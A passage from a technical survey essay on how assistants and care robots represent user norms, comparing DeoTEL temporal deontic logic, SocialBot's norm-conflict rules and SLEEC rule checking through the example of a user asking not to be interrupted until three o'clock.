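- □(emergency → Pᵐ(∼quarantine, solved))

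If the man's building catches fire, he may leave. While the permission lasts, O quarantine doesn't hold, so he violates nothing and owes no fine. But the repeater for the quarantine duty keeps running, and the duty binds him again after the emergency is over, if he still hasn't tested negative. (The rule about the end of the lockdown would now have to cancel Mᵈ instead of M, because they are different repeaters.)

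A permission can also be limited to a single use by adding the permitted act to its stopping conditions. The paper's example is the right to return a product before a deadline. Dana could use the same form to say "you can interrupt me once".

### Dana's afternoon, state by state

Dana's request, the alarm and her release need three rules of the same shapes. As in the deadline logics, q stands for her request, i for an interruption, t for three o'clock and r for her release:

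- Request: □(q → Mᵈ(∼i, t))
- Alarm: □(alarm → Pᵐ(i, cleared))
- Release: □(r → ∼Mᵈ(∼i, t))

The duty repeats the formula Oᵈ∼i, which amounts to "not P i → F i": interrupting is forbidden unless it is explicitly permitted. With one state per minute, the afternoon goes like this (leaving out Dana's permission for her daughter's calls for now):

| Time | What happens | Duty repeater | Permission repeater | Interrupting |
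|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Dana asks for quiet | in force | absent | forbidden |
| 13:20 | A parcel notice arrives | in force | absent | forbidden |
| 14:05 | The smoke alarm sounds | in force | in force | permitted |
| 14:15 | Someone clears the alarm | in force | in force | permitted |
| 14:16 | Nothing | in force | absent | forbidden |
| 14:20 | The colleague says "go ahead" | in force | absent | forbidden |
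| 14:30 | Dana says "I'm free" | cancelled | absent | not forbidden |
| 15:00 | The clock reaches three | absent | absent | not forbidden |

The duty begins in the same state as the request, whereas in the event calculus it begins one step later. The alarm suspends the prohibition but not the repeater that renews it at each step, so the prohibition returns at 14:16. If the designer had used M instead of Mᵈ, F i and ∼F i would both hold at 14:05, and the program would have no answer set.

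After her release, interrupting is not forbidden, but nobody has explicitly permitted it, so a later rule that required explicit permission would still block the parcel announcement.

A stopping condition ends the duty one state later than a cancellation does, because it prevents copying into the *next* state rather than the *current* one. If Dana had said nothing at 14:30, the duty would still have held at 15:00 and would have ended at 15:01. Her release at 14:30 ends it at 14:30. The permission also lasts an extra minute, so the assistant may still interrupt at 14:15. A designer who wants the duty to end at exactly 15:00 can make t true at 14:59 or add a rule that cancels the duty at 15:00.

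Cancellation has a more serious problem when Dana changes her mind quickly. Suppose she says "don't interrupt me until three" at 13:00 and "never mind, I'm free" within the same minute. The request makes Mᵈ(∼i, t) true and the release makes ∼Mᵈ(∼i, t) true in the same state. No set can contain both, so the program has no answer set for the entire afternoon and gives no result even for what is permitted during the alarm. The quarantine rules have the same problem if somebody tests positive on the day the lockdown ends.

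A designer can fix this by giving the release priority:

□(q ∧ not r → Mᵈ(∼i, t))

But "I'm free... actually, no, give me until three" also counts as a release, even though the request for more time came last. Putting each of Dana's sentences in its own state would be safer.

### More than one kind of interruption

The permission for the daughter's calls is harder to represent. Soldà and colleagues have a pattern for rules of the form "X counts as Y". For example, quarantine counts as confinement, so a ban on confinement also bans quarantine. If putting through the daughter's call (d) counts as an interruption (i), F i implies F d, which contradicts the permission P d that Dana gave at 13:40. A default version of the rule could avoid the contradiction, but putting the call through would still make i true while F i held, and the program would record a breach.

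A simpler approach omits i and gives each kind of message its own repeater. All the repeaters start when Dana asks for quiet. The permission at 13:40 is then Rep(P d, ∅), which has no stopping conditions and lasts until somebody cancels it. The alarm can trigger permission for every kind of message or only for smoke warnings, depending on how the designer reads Dana's instruction. A duty to warn Dana could not replace the permission, because an obligation alone doesn't count as explicit permission in DeoTEL. The prohibition would remain and conflict with the duty.

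If Dana says at 14:00, "Actually, make it four," the new deadline creates a new repeater. This is much like putting the end time into the fluent in the event calculus. But "I'm free" must now cancel both repeaters for each kind of message, so the release rule gets longer with every deadline she might name.

If the assistant reads out the parcel notice anyway, the program counts one violation per state, so an announcement that spans two minutes counts as two violations. An apology could be represented like the fine, as an achievement obligation that a violation triggers.

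### How hard it is to compute, and what software exists

Deciding whether an arbitrary set of DeoTEL formulas has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the length of the formulas. Part of the reason is that DeoTEL can express problems such as finding a plan that is guaranteed to work when the agent doesn't fully know the initial state.

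Soldà and colleagues also identify a PSPACE-complete fragment, which needs only polynomial memory and translates compactly into linear temporal logic. In this fragment, conclusions about a state can depend only on that state and the one before, and no statement can support itself through a circle of rules. All the paper's examples fit within this fragment, and Dana's rules have the same form. Her afternoon is also a known list of events over 121 states, so working out what the assistant may do is much easier than the general problem.

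DeoTEL covers only one agent. O p doesn't specify who has the duty or to whom they owe it, and nothing in the logic represents the power to release somebody from it, so the designer has to define r as a release by Dana. Soldà and colleagues leave duties among several agents to later work. As in linear temporal logic, states have no clock times. Separate work, such as *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026), covers those.

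No one appears to have released an implementation of DeoTEL with repeaters. Soldà and colleagues planned to use Potassco's *telingo*, which solves answer set programs containing temporal formulas. They also proved that DeoTEL programs can be translated into the logic behind *telingo*, so a programmer could write the two repeater axioms by hand.

Cabalar and Moar's tool, deolingo, implements the version of the logic without time. It can print the reasons for an obligation or permission in ordinary English. In one of its examples, a cottage must not have a fence without explicit permission, and its output gives the reason the fence is permitted, which is that the cottage is by the sea. The tool also has a diagnostic mode that turns the weakened axiom D into a soft constraint, so a clash of duties produces a labelled inconsistency instead of no answer. This mode would help to find a missing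 permission for the smoke warning, but not to diagnose a request and a release in the same state, because that contradiction doesn't involve axiom D.

Cabalar and Moar name a temporal extension based on DeoTEL as their main next step. *Deolingo* (Manteiga Moar, 2024), the master's thesis behind the tool of the same name, explored a connection to telingo before the DeoTEL paper came out. The tool's documentation includes an option to run programs through telingo but lists no repeater operator.

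*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses deolingo to supervise a learning agent that drives a taxi. The supervisor blocks actions, or adds punishments when the agent violates a norm, and explains why it allowed one action and not others. The taxi's norms include provisions for emergencies, so the system is fairly close to what Dana's assistant would need, but it lacks duties that last until a stated time.

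### Treating a duty as a constraint

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) encodes duties in answer set programming without an operator for "obligatory". An obligation to do p is a constraint that rejects every answer set without p. Because people break obligations, the paper adds a condition c that lifts the constraint, using the rule "c ← not p ∧ not c". If p is false and nothing else establishes c, the rule derives c from its own absence, so no answer set survives. If another rule establishes c, the constraint has no effect. This handles Chisholm's puzzle easily, because violating the original duty removes it and leaves only the duty that applies afterwards. A longer example, about returning a borrowed car by noon, compares clock times directly and runs on an existing solver. If the borrower falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the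 afternoon, the program has an answer set that lists the late return as an exception. Without an excuse, the same late return leaves no answer set. For Dana's request, a designer would have to choose what c stands for. If only emergencies count, an interruption about the parcel leaves no answer set for the afternoon. If any interruption counts, the constraint disappears as soon as the assistant breaks it. DeoTEL keeps F i in the answer set alongside the interruption, so the program can detect the breach and still require silence a minute later.

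## SocialBot: when a user's later statement changes an earlier one

In the systems described so far, a designer had to decide in advance which of Dana's sentences would cancel which duty. SocialBot, a chat agent from Northwestern University, works this out by comparing what a new statement covers with what the earlier ones covered. It runs in Microsoft Teams, where it learns which foods, drinks and academic subjects the members of a computer science department like. It shares a member's preferences with other members if that person allows it.

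*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) gives the example of a woman called Karli, who first says "Do not share my medical records." After getting married, she says "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking," and after having children, she says that the agent must share her health conditions with them. She never restates the whole policy, so the agent has to work out how the three statements combine.

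### From a sentence to a norm frame

SocialBot stores each statement as a norm frame, which has slots for a context, a behaviour and an evaluation. The context lists what must be true for the norm to apply, and an empty context is always true. Dana's sentences would become:

| | 13:00 | 13:40 | 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Don't interrupt me until 15:00" | "You can put my daughter's calls through" | "You may interrupt me" |
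| Context | it is before 15:00 today | empty | empty |
| Behaviour | the assistant interrupts Dana | the assistant puts her daughter's call through | the assistant interrupts Dana |
| Evaluation | impermissible | optional | optional |

The last column replaces "I'm free", which SocialBot wouldn't recognise as a norm because its hand-written parsing rules detect only commands and words such as "may", "should" and "must".

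The frames record what Dana said, which Olson and colleagues keep separate from what she now believes. Her later sentences leave the earlier frames unchanged. Whenever the agent is about to act, it works out from all the frames whether Dana believes the action is permissible at that moment, and it goes ahead with the plan only if she does. SocialBot stores each frame under the person who spoke, so the colleague's "go ahead" at 14:20 doesn't affect its model of Dana. This is the right result, although the system does not represent the power to revoke a norm.

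The method depends on determining when one behaviour is a kind of another. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes SocialBot in detail, provides a test for this. To check whether putting a call through counts as interrupting, the program creates an example call, adds it to a temporary database alongside its general knowledge, and tries to prove that an interruption occurred. If it succeeds, putting a call through "entails" interrupting. The program will find no connection between Dana's first two sentences unless somebody has entered the fact that calls interrupt people.

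### Which statement wins

Two statements with incompatible evaluations can conflict in three ways:

- Directly, when they cover the same behaviour: "Don't interrupt me" and "You may interrupt me."
- Indirectly, when one covers everything the other does and more: "Don't interrupt me" and "You can put my daughter's calls through."
- By intersecting, when they only overlap: "Don't use the loudspeaker" and "You can put my daughter's calls through."

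SocialBot handles all three with one rule and two exceptions. Under Inference Rule 1, Dana believes that behaviour b is permissible in context c if she has stated a permission for b₁ in context c₁, c entails c₁, b entails b₁, and no prohibition defeats the permission. A prohibition on b₂ that is active in c defeats it in either of these cases:

- Exception 1.1: she stated the prohibition after the permission, and b₁ entails b₂.
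- Exception 1.2: b entails b₂, but b₁ does not entail b₂. The order of the two statements doesn't matter.

So a permission beats a ban on the same act only if it came later and covers nothing outside the ban.

Dana's permission for her daughter's calls meets both conditions, because it came after the ban and every such call is an interruption. It therefore creates a narrow exception to the ban. "You may interrupt me" also meets them, because it came later and is exactly as broad as the ban, so the ban has no further effect. The permission for her daughter's calls extends beyond a ban on the loudspeaker, however, since the assistant could use the phone. The ban therefore takes priority where the two overlap, and the assistant has to use the phone for the daughter's calls.

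None of these rules depends on whether the assistant has obeyed. If it wrongly read out the parcel notice at 13:20, the ban would still be in force at 13:21.

### Broad permissions and narrow bans

Suppose Dana had banned only work email, by saying "Don't tell me about work email," and then said at 14:30, "You may interrupt me." The permission is broader than the ban, so Exception 1.2 applies and the ban stands. It would also stand if she had said the two sentences in the opposite order. To lift it, she has to say "You may tell me about work email."

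Whether this is what she means depends on why she banned email. If she had sworn off work email for the week, the assistant should keep the ban in place. But if the email ban was the only thing keeping the assistant quiet that afternoon, "You may interrupt me" has no point unless it lifts the ban, and most listeners would take it that way. Both cases produce the same two frames, so SocialBot can't distinguish between the cases.

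Exception 1.1 can produce a worse result. Suppose Dana told the assistant months ago, "You may always warn me about smoke." Her request at 13:00 is later and broader, so it defeats that permission, and the assistant says nothing about the fire at 14:05. Hardly anyone who asks for quiet means that. Putting the alarm in the context slot doesn't help, because "When the smoke alarm is sounding, you may interrupt me" permits the same behaviour that the later request forbids, and the exceptions depend only on how broad the behaviours are, not the contexts.

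Judges face the same question with statutes, and in this situation they tend to decide it the other way. A specific law prevails over a general one, whichever came first, unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employment preference for Native Americans survived a later, general ban on discrimination, partly because the preference was a specific statute for a specific situation. The Court later relied on the same principle in a case about where people can sue national banks.

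The email ban also has a legal counterpart. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Implied Repeal by Later Law* (2025), a later general law repeals earlier special ones if it purports to set up a uniform and mandatory system for the whole class of subjects. A judge can therefore consider the later law's purpose, but SocialBot has no equivalent step.

Both of SocialBot's exceptions favour prohibitions. This is sensible for medical records, where a mistaken refusal usually means Karli's husband has to ask her himself, but less sensible for a fire, when a warning is safer than silence. A designer could leave the permission check out of the plan for smoke warnings, since the planner checks only the conditions the designer gives each plan. But then nothing Dana said could block a smoke warning, even if she was testing the alarm.

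Exception 1.1 also matters if Dana asks for quiet again at 16:00, this time until 17:00. In the event calculus, the permission for her daughter's calls carries over by inertia. SocialBot blocks those calls because the new ban is later and broader than the permission, which takes effect again only when the ban lapses at 17:00. Dana would therefore have to allow her daughter's calls again every time she asked for quiet.

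### What happens at three o'clock

SocialBot has no event that ends a norm. Without a new statement from Dana, her ban stops applying only when its context stops being true, so the context has to include the end time. Dana's frame uses "before 15:00 today" because "before 15:00" would be true again the next morning. SocialBot takes its context from facts in the current conversation, so a designer would also have to make the time of day available. Otherwise, the program could never prove that the ban was active.

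The parser looks for times and places in a sentence and leaves the context empty if it finds none. If it failed to recognise "until 15:00", it would record a permanent ban. None of the thesis's test sentences for the parser contains a clock time or the word "until".

Olson designed norm frames so that a later remark could fill in an empty slot, but the example in the thesis does this incorrectly. Karli forbids the agent to cook peppers with a plastic spatula and later says she's okay with it if her son is asleep. Olson adds "her son is asleep" to the context of the ban. By the thesis's own definition of a context, the ban now applies *only* while he is asleep, which is the opposite of what Karli said. Olson should have added a new frame that permits the behaviour in that context. Filling in the slot would work if Dana said "Don't interrupt me" and then added "until three, I mean", because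 "until three" describes when the ban applies.

After 15:00 the ban is inactive, but whether the assistant may speak depends on what the program assumes when Dana has said nothing relevant. Olson describes two assumptions:

- Prohibitive closure: if the program can't prove that she believes a behaviour is permissible, it assumes that she believes it is impermissible.
- Permissive closure: if the program can't prove that she believes a behaviour is impermissible, it assumes that she believes it is permissible.

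Prohibitive and permissive closure both use negation as failure. Olson considers prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure more reasonable for simple ones, such as sitting on a couch. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure and Inference Rule 1. For permissive closure, Olson provides Inference Rule 2, under which a behaviour is impermissible if an active ban covers it and no later permission defeats that ban.

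Under prohibitive closure, Dana's request at 13:00 doesn't change what the assistant does about the parcel. The assistant was already silent because she had never permitted interruptions, and it stays silent after 15:00 for the same reason. Dana could fix this by saying "You may interrupt me" when she first sets up the assistant. Her request at 13:00 then defeats this standing permission until 15:00, when the permission takes effect again.

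| Time | Message | Prohibitive closure | Prohibitive closure with a standing permission | Permissive closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:50 | Parcel notice | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 13:20 | Parcel notice | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 13:50 | Daughter's call | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 14:05 | Smoke warning | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 15:01, if Dana hasn't lifted the ban | Parcel notice | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

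The last column assumes a correction to Inference Rule 2. As printed in the thesis, the rule's only exception requires the later permission to be no broader than the ban, but doesn't require the permission to cover the behaviour in question. Dana's permission for her daughter's calls would therefore lift the whole ban, and the assistant could read out the parcel notice at 13:41. The correction adds a test that b entails the permitted behaviour. Olson states that the theorems about Inference Rule 1 also hold under permissive closure, but omits the proofs to save space.

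### How the earlier calculus differs

SocialBot's rules developed from a more cautious logic, the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus, which Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) describe in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. As in standard deontic logic, "you must help me cook" implies "you must cook", and "do not cook" implies "do not cook vegetables". If an activity is optional, anything more general is not forbidden and anything more specific is not obligatory. A later conflicting statement can defeat any of these inferences.

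The calculus has separate symbols for what a person said and what she believes, and each statement includes a time. In the calculus, inconsistent statements indicate that she changed her mind or that the listener inferred too much from the earlier one.

Olson and colleagues conclude that recency is the only rule needed to resolve true conflicts. They call the familiar preference for the more specific norm a "red herring" because it gives the right answer only where there was no conflict to resolve. For example, the narrower norm "you cannot cook vegetables" stands alongside "you must cook" because the listener can obey both by cooking something else.

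This argument doesn't apply to SocialBot. In the calculus, "interrupting me is optional" implies that at least one way of interrupting is acceptable, but not that every way is, so it doesn't conflict with a ban on work email. SocialBot treats "You may interrupt me" as permission for every kind of interruption, including news of work email, so that permission conflicts with the ban. Exception 1.2 resolves the conflict by giving the ban priority.

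Olson admits that SocialBot's broader reading would be unsound under the semantics behind the calculus and will sometimes permit too much, but considers it reasonably safe because users can add exceptions. That may be good enough for a conversation about juice, but it is less reassuring for private information such as Dana's test results, because she might discover the missing exception only when the assistant announces them to her guests.

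The calculus also makes no assumption about what a person believes when her statements don't settle the matter. This is fine for a theory, but an assistant with a parcel notice has to either announce it or stay silent. The thesis corrects some of the calculus's exception conditions. According to the thesis, a program applying the calculus might also never finish, because a behaviour can entail infinitely many others. SocialBot avoids this problem by restricting contexts and behaviours to lists of simple statements.

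SocialBot also treats every obligation as only a permission. If Dana said "You must warn me about smoke" after asking for quiet, the assistant would be allowed to warn her but not required to. Olson leaves for future work the question of how obligations should lead to plans.

SocialBot can't weigh the wishes of several people either. If Dana's partner is asleep in the same room and has asked for silence, the designer has to choose whose beliefs the plan will check. The thesis contains a separate theory for working out what a group believes from its members' statements, but SocialBot doesn't use it. In that theory, the order of the statements makes no difference.

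### The experiment

Olson and Salas-Damian tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues that covered every combination of the conflicts, preferences, statements and questions they considered. In each dialogue, a user states two preferences and two norms about sharing them, and then someone asks about that user's preferences. Olson and Salas-Damian supplied the correct answers by hand, and SocialBot's answers matched them in every dialogue.

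In dialogue 766, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the answer labelled correct is "I can't say." This follows from the rules because the permission also covers people other than Socrates, so the two statements overlap only partly. But Plato could easily have meant juice as an exception to the prohibition. The perfect score is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly to these sentences, but finding out whether the rules match what speakers mean would require asking the speakers.

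The statistical comparison is with a program that guesses at random among five possible answers, which is easy to beat. The thesis prints twenty sample dialogues in an appendix, and a program that always said "I can't say" would get ten of them right. In another six, somebody asks about pizza, which Plato never mentioned, so SocialBot answers "I don't know" before it checks any norms. Only the remaining four test whether it shares something that it is allowed to share. (The proportions in the full set may differ.)

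Some answers labelled correct also reveal what the user wanted to keep private. In the simplified plan that Olson prints, SocialBot first looks up the preference, replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing, and checks the user's norms only if it finds something. When Aristotle asks whether Plato dislikes juice and SocialBot replies "I can't say," Aristotle can work out that Plato dislikes it.

The test covers one type of action, sharing a preference, for which Olson and Salas-Damian wrote 57 specialised parsing rules. None of the printed dialogues includes a time limit or a third norm that changes the situation again.

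Olson also tested an earlier set of parsing rules on 105 sentences about everyday behaviour. The parser recognised 48 of the 50 norms but mistook 2 of the 55 other sentences, including "Jack was reading on the airplane", for norms. The thesis describes all 105 as a training set, so the parser might do worse on sentences that Olson hadn't collected.

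## Rules for care robots: exceptions for refusal and emergency

SocialBot would let Dana's request for quiet block a smoke warning, because it has no way to represent urgency. Engineers who build care robots try to settle such cases before a robot is put into use. Many write SLEEC rules, which put social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into practice. Lawyers, ethicists, doctors and engineers draft the rules together, and software checks them for conflicts.

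### How a rule works

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language for these rules. Its main elements are events, such as a smoke alarm going off, and measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as whether somebody is nearby. The basic form of a rule is "when trigger then response within a time", for example "when the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes". A response can also ban an action, but every ban needs a time limit so that no rule disables an action permanently.

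The word "otherwise" adds a fallback for a missed deadline. In the paper's example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a bystander must sound its alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

The word "unless" adds an exception, or defeater. The standard example is about curtains, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) uses it throughout:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, then open them,
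- unless the user is undressed, in which case leave them closed and explain why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case open them.

Each "unless" overrides everything before it, so the last exception whose condition is true determines what the robot does. When the user is undressed, for example, the robot keeps the curtains closed if she is calm but opens them if she is highly distressed.

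Researchers disagree about what happens when a later condition is true and an earlier one is false. Getir Yaman and colleagues let the later one win regardless. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use code that reaches an exception only if all the earlier conditions are true as well. This makes no difference to the curtains, because a dressed user gets them opened either way. It does matter for their own mealtime rule, which is for a robot that looks after patients with diabetes:

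- If the patient isn't ready to eat, remind them,
- unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse,
- unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform the nurse,
- unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert the nurse.

If a patient is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia, the robot alerts the nurse under the first reading but only reminds the patient to eat under the second. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted this strict nesting for an exercise rule, in which the robot should try encouragement before it asks about physical problems, but the nesting looks like a mistake in the mealtime rule.

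### The refused call and the smoke alarm

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between two sensible rules. A robot finds a person on the floor who does not assent to an emergency call, so one rule forbids the call. Then the smoke alarm sounds, and another rule requires the call within 300 seconds.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through a version with shorter time limits. Their robot, ALMI, is a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

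- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

R3 bans calls for four minutes after a refusal, although the paper's discussion of the rule gives three. Suppose the person falls and refuses help at 14:04, and the alarm sounds at 14:05. R2 requires a call by 14:07 and R3 forbids one until 14:08, so the robot can't obey both. If the alarm sounds at 14:07 instead, the rules don't conflict, because the robot can wait until the ban ends at 14:08 and still call before 14:09, though few people would want it to wait.

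*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) explains how LEGOS-SLEEC finds such conflicts by translating the rules into first-order logic. A trace is a finite list of moments, each with a clock time, the events at that time and the value of every measure. A rule has a "situational conflict" if some trace triggers it without having broken any rule so far, yet no continuation of that trace obeys all the rules. A satisfiability checker, which looks for values that make a set of formulas true, searches for such a trace. The search can also fix some later values of the measures. In this example, it would find the trace with the fall, the refusal and the alarm.

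The tool then shows the history to the people who wrote the rules and highlights the conflicting clauses. An older version listed all 15 measures for the ALMI conflict, but its users needed only three, so the new version shows just those. Four people tried both versions, and each resolved a conflict faster with the new one, though on a different case study.

Getir Yaman and colleagues use a timed process algebra, a notation for programs that run side by side. Each rule becomes a process that allows some events and blocks others, and a special event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Two rules run in parallel, and an event that both mention can happen only if both allow it. A model checker then explores every possible run, looking for a deadlock. With one tock per minute, it would find this one:

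fall, no assent, tock, smoke alarm, tock, tock

At this point R2 forbids letting another minute pass without a call, and R3 forbids the call, so nothing can happen. A separate check finds runs in which time can pass but no other event can occur.

The process algebra compares rules two at a time. This keeps each check small, but Feng and colleagues consider it a limitation because their own method examines the whole set together. But the process algebra can also check a robot's design against the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot is designed to finish fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The checker produces a run in which five minutes pass before the call, one minute more than R3 allows.

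### Repairing the rules

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban in R3 to one minute. The robot has two minutes to report smoke, so the ban now always ends in time.

This removes the contradiction, but the person's refusal now blocks the call for only a minute. If the smoke alarm sounds ten seconds after the refusal, the robot must wait another 50 seconds before calling. Adding an exception such as "unless the smoke alarm is sounding" wouldn't help if the alarm started after the fall, because the robot checks a rule's conditions only once, when the trigger occurs, and not again while the ban runs. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how ALMI would enforce the rules in operation, they give a simultaneous smoke alarm priority over the ban. That is surely better, but the repaired rule doesn't include this priority.

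*ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, in the Normative Requirements Repository, contains another repair. Originally, the robot had to call for help immediately unless the person did not assent. In the corrected version, it first asks whether to call, and is barred from calling only if the person does not assent when asked. The formal version adds an event for the question. This is closer to how people handle refusals, although someone who can't answer still counts as not assenting.

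Finding a repair is hard for people who can't read a list of events and tocks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that passes the model checker's output to a language model, which explains the conflict in ordinary English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested it. With the language model, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, they fixed two of four before the 25-minute limit. Both groups used the language model first, then worked unaided on a different case study, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

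### Assent as a yes-or-no value

ALMI's rules represent assent with a Boolean measure, humanAssents. It is false both when a person firmly refuses and when they are unconscious and can't answer.

Calinescu and colleagues found this problem with a different LEGOS check. The designer states something the robot must be able to do, and the tool looks for a trace in which the robot does it without breaking a rule. Under R3, the tool found no trace in which the robot called emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. The researchers therefore added a second measure, userResponsive, and limited the ban to people who are responsive and do not assent. To set userResponsive, the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained model to detect a response.

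| Person on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Clearly refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Is conscious but silent | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Is confused and says no | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |

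Under the repaired rule, the robot calls for help if the user doesn't respond. A user who is just ignoring the robot will get an unwanted visit, but that is usually better than leaving an injured person on the floor.

Confusion is a harder case, and not a rare one for ALMI, whose designers worked with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. A person with a head injury who mumbles "no, no, I'm fine" is responsive and does not assent, so the robot treats this as an informed refusal. A groan might have the same effect if the robot counts it as a response. The rule has no measure of whether the person is able to decide. The definitions in *LEGOS-SLEEC* include a Boolean for unconsciousness and a three-step scale for distress, but neither would identify someone who is calm and confused.

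The person's condition can also change after the robot has read both measures. If she refuses help at 14:04 and faints 30 seconds later, the ban on calling still runs until 14:05. After that the robot may call, but it doesn't have to unless it reports the fall again as a new event. The language also assumes that a measure's value is available immediately, but asking a question and waiting for an answer takes several seconds.

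Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch of this kind. They describe consent as an ongoing process that may need renewing only over days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. A Boolean also doesn't record what the person was told or whether she was free to refuse, and both affect whether her consent is legally valid.

### Urgency as a time limit

ALMI's rules express urgency only as a time limit in minutes. The robot has two minutes to act after a smoke alarm and four after a fall, but the shorter limit doesn't give the smoke rule priority over a ban on the same action, so the conflict between the two rules remains unresolved.

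Kleijwegt and colleagues illustrate a conflict between rules with an example that uses a graded measure, emergencyLevel. One rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall, unless the level is above L4, in which case the response is just to call. Another forbids the call for two minutes if the level is below L2. A fall with a level below L2 therefore makes the call both required and forbidden.

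The exception for serious emergencies also has a problem, because it sets no time limit and the two tools treat a missing limit differently. In the process algebra, a response without a limit may happen at any time, so the robot must report a moderate emergency within two minutes but can take any amount of time to report a serious one. In the logic that Feng and colleagues use, a missing limit means a limit of zero, so the robot must call at once. Writing a time limit after every response would avoid this problem.

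### Grading the conditions

A Boolean value can't represent how dressed or how distressed a person is. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, rewrite the curtain rule in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. They also replace "unless", which they consider ambiguous, with "if", "else if" and "else".

In one example, a user scores each kind of garment by how dressed it makes her feel and sets a threshold of 0.8. Tops score 0.4 and bottoms score 0.5, so a T-shirt and trousers together score 0.9 and count as dressed. One sock and a hat together score only 0.23, which is below the threshold.

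For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A set of rules assigns each combination of readings a typical distress value D of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 (low, medium or high). A person can partly fit several rules at once. Each rule's weight w is the lowest of the degrees to which its four conditions hold, and the final score is a weighted average:

D* = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

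If medium rules have a total weight of 0.55 and high rules 0.45, then D* is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi use this score as their example and set the threshold for "highly distressed" at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. They justify this threshold by saying high distress dominates above 0.6, but in this calculation the medium rules have the larger total weight.

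The final decision is still yes or no, so an undressed user's curtains stay closed at a distress level of 0.59 and open at 0.61. The method checks dress and distress against separate thresholds, so someone who is almost dressed must be just as distressed as someone who is naked before the curtains open. The paper illustrates the method with this one case and reports no trial with users. The robot could also mistake exercise for distress, since both raise readings such as heart rate.

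### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues (April 2026) built software that applies SLEEC rules during operation. It works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs an executable model of the rules and gets back a list of obligations.
3. An executor turns the obligations into tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned.

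An administrator can load new rules without rewriting the robot's main program.

In a test of nine rules for the diabetes robot, the software produced the expected obligations for all 750 randomly generated sets of conditions. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. With artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, the time needed to run the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Real rule sets are much smaller, and the largest the researchers found in earlier work has 39 rules.

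These results show that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not whether a robot can tell that a patient is in REM sleep, because the tests supplied the conditions directly. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't carry out "wake them within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse".

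### Writing Dana's request as a rule

Dana's request may not belong in a SLEEC rule. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, write that SLEEC rules "do not encode individual user preferences" and instead reflect values that society recognises. Yet one of the diabetes robot's rules is to encourage a tired patient unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence, and their paper about that robot suggests adapting rules to individual users. The two positions are compatible if the rule is general and the preference is one of its conditions. Under such a rule, the robot would have to respect any user's request for quiet, and it would look up whether Dana has made one.

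The most direct translation puts her request in the trigger:

when AskQuiet then not Interrupt within 120 minutes

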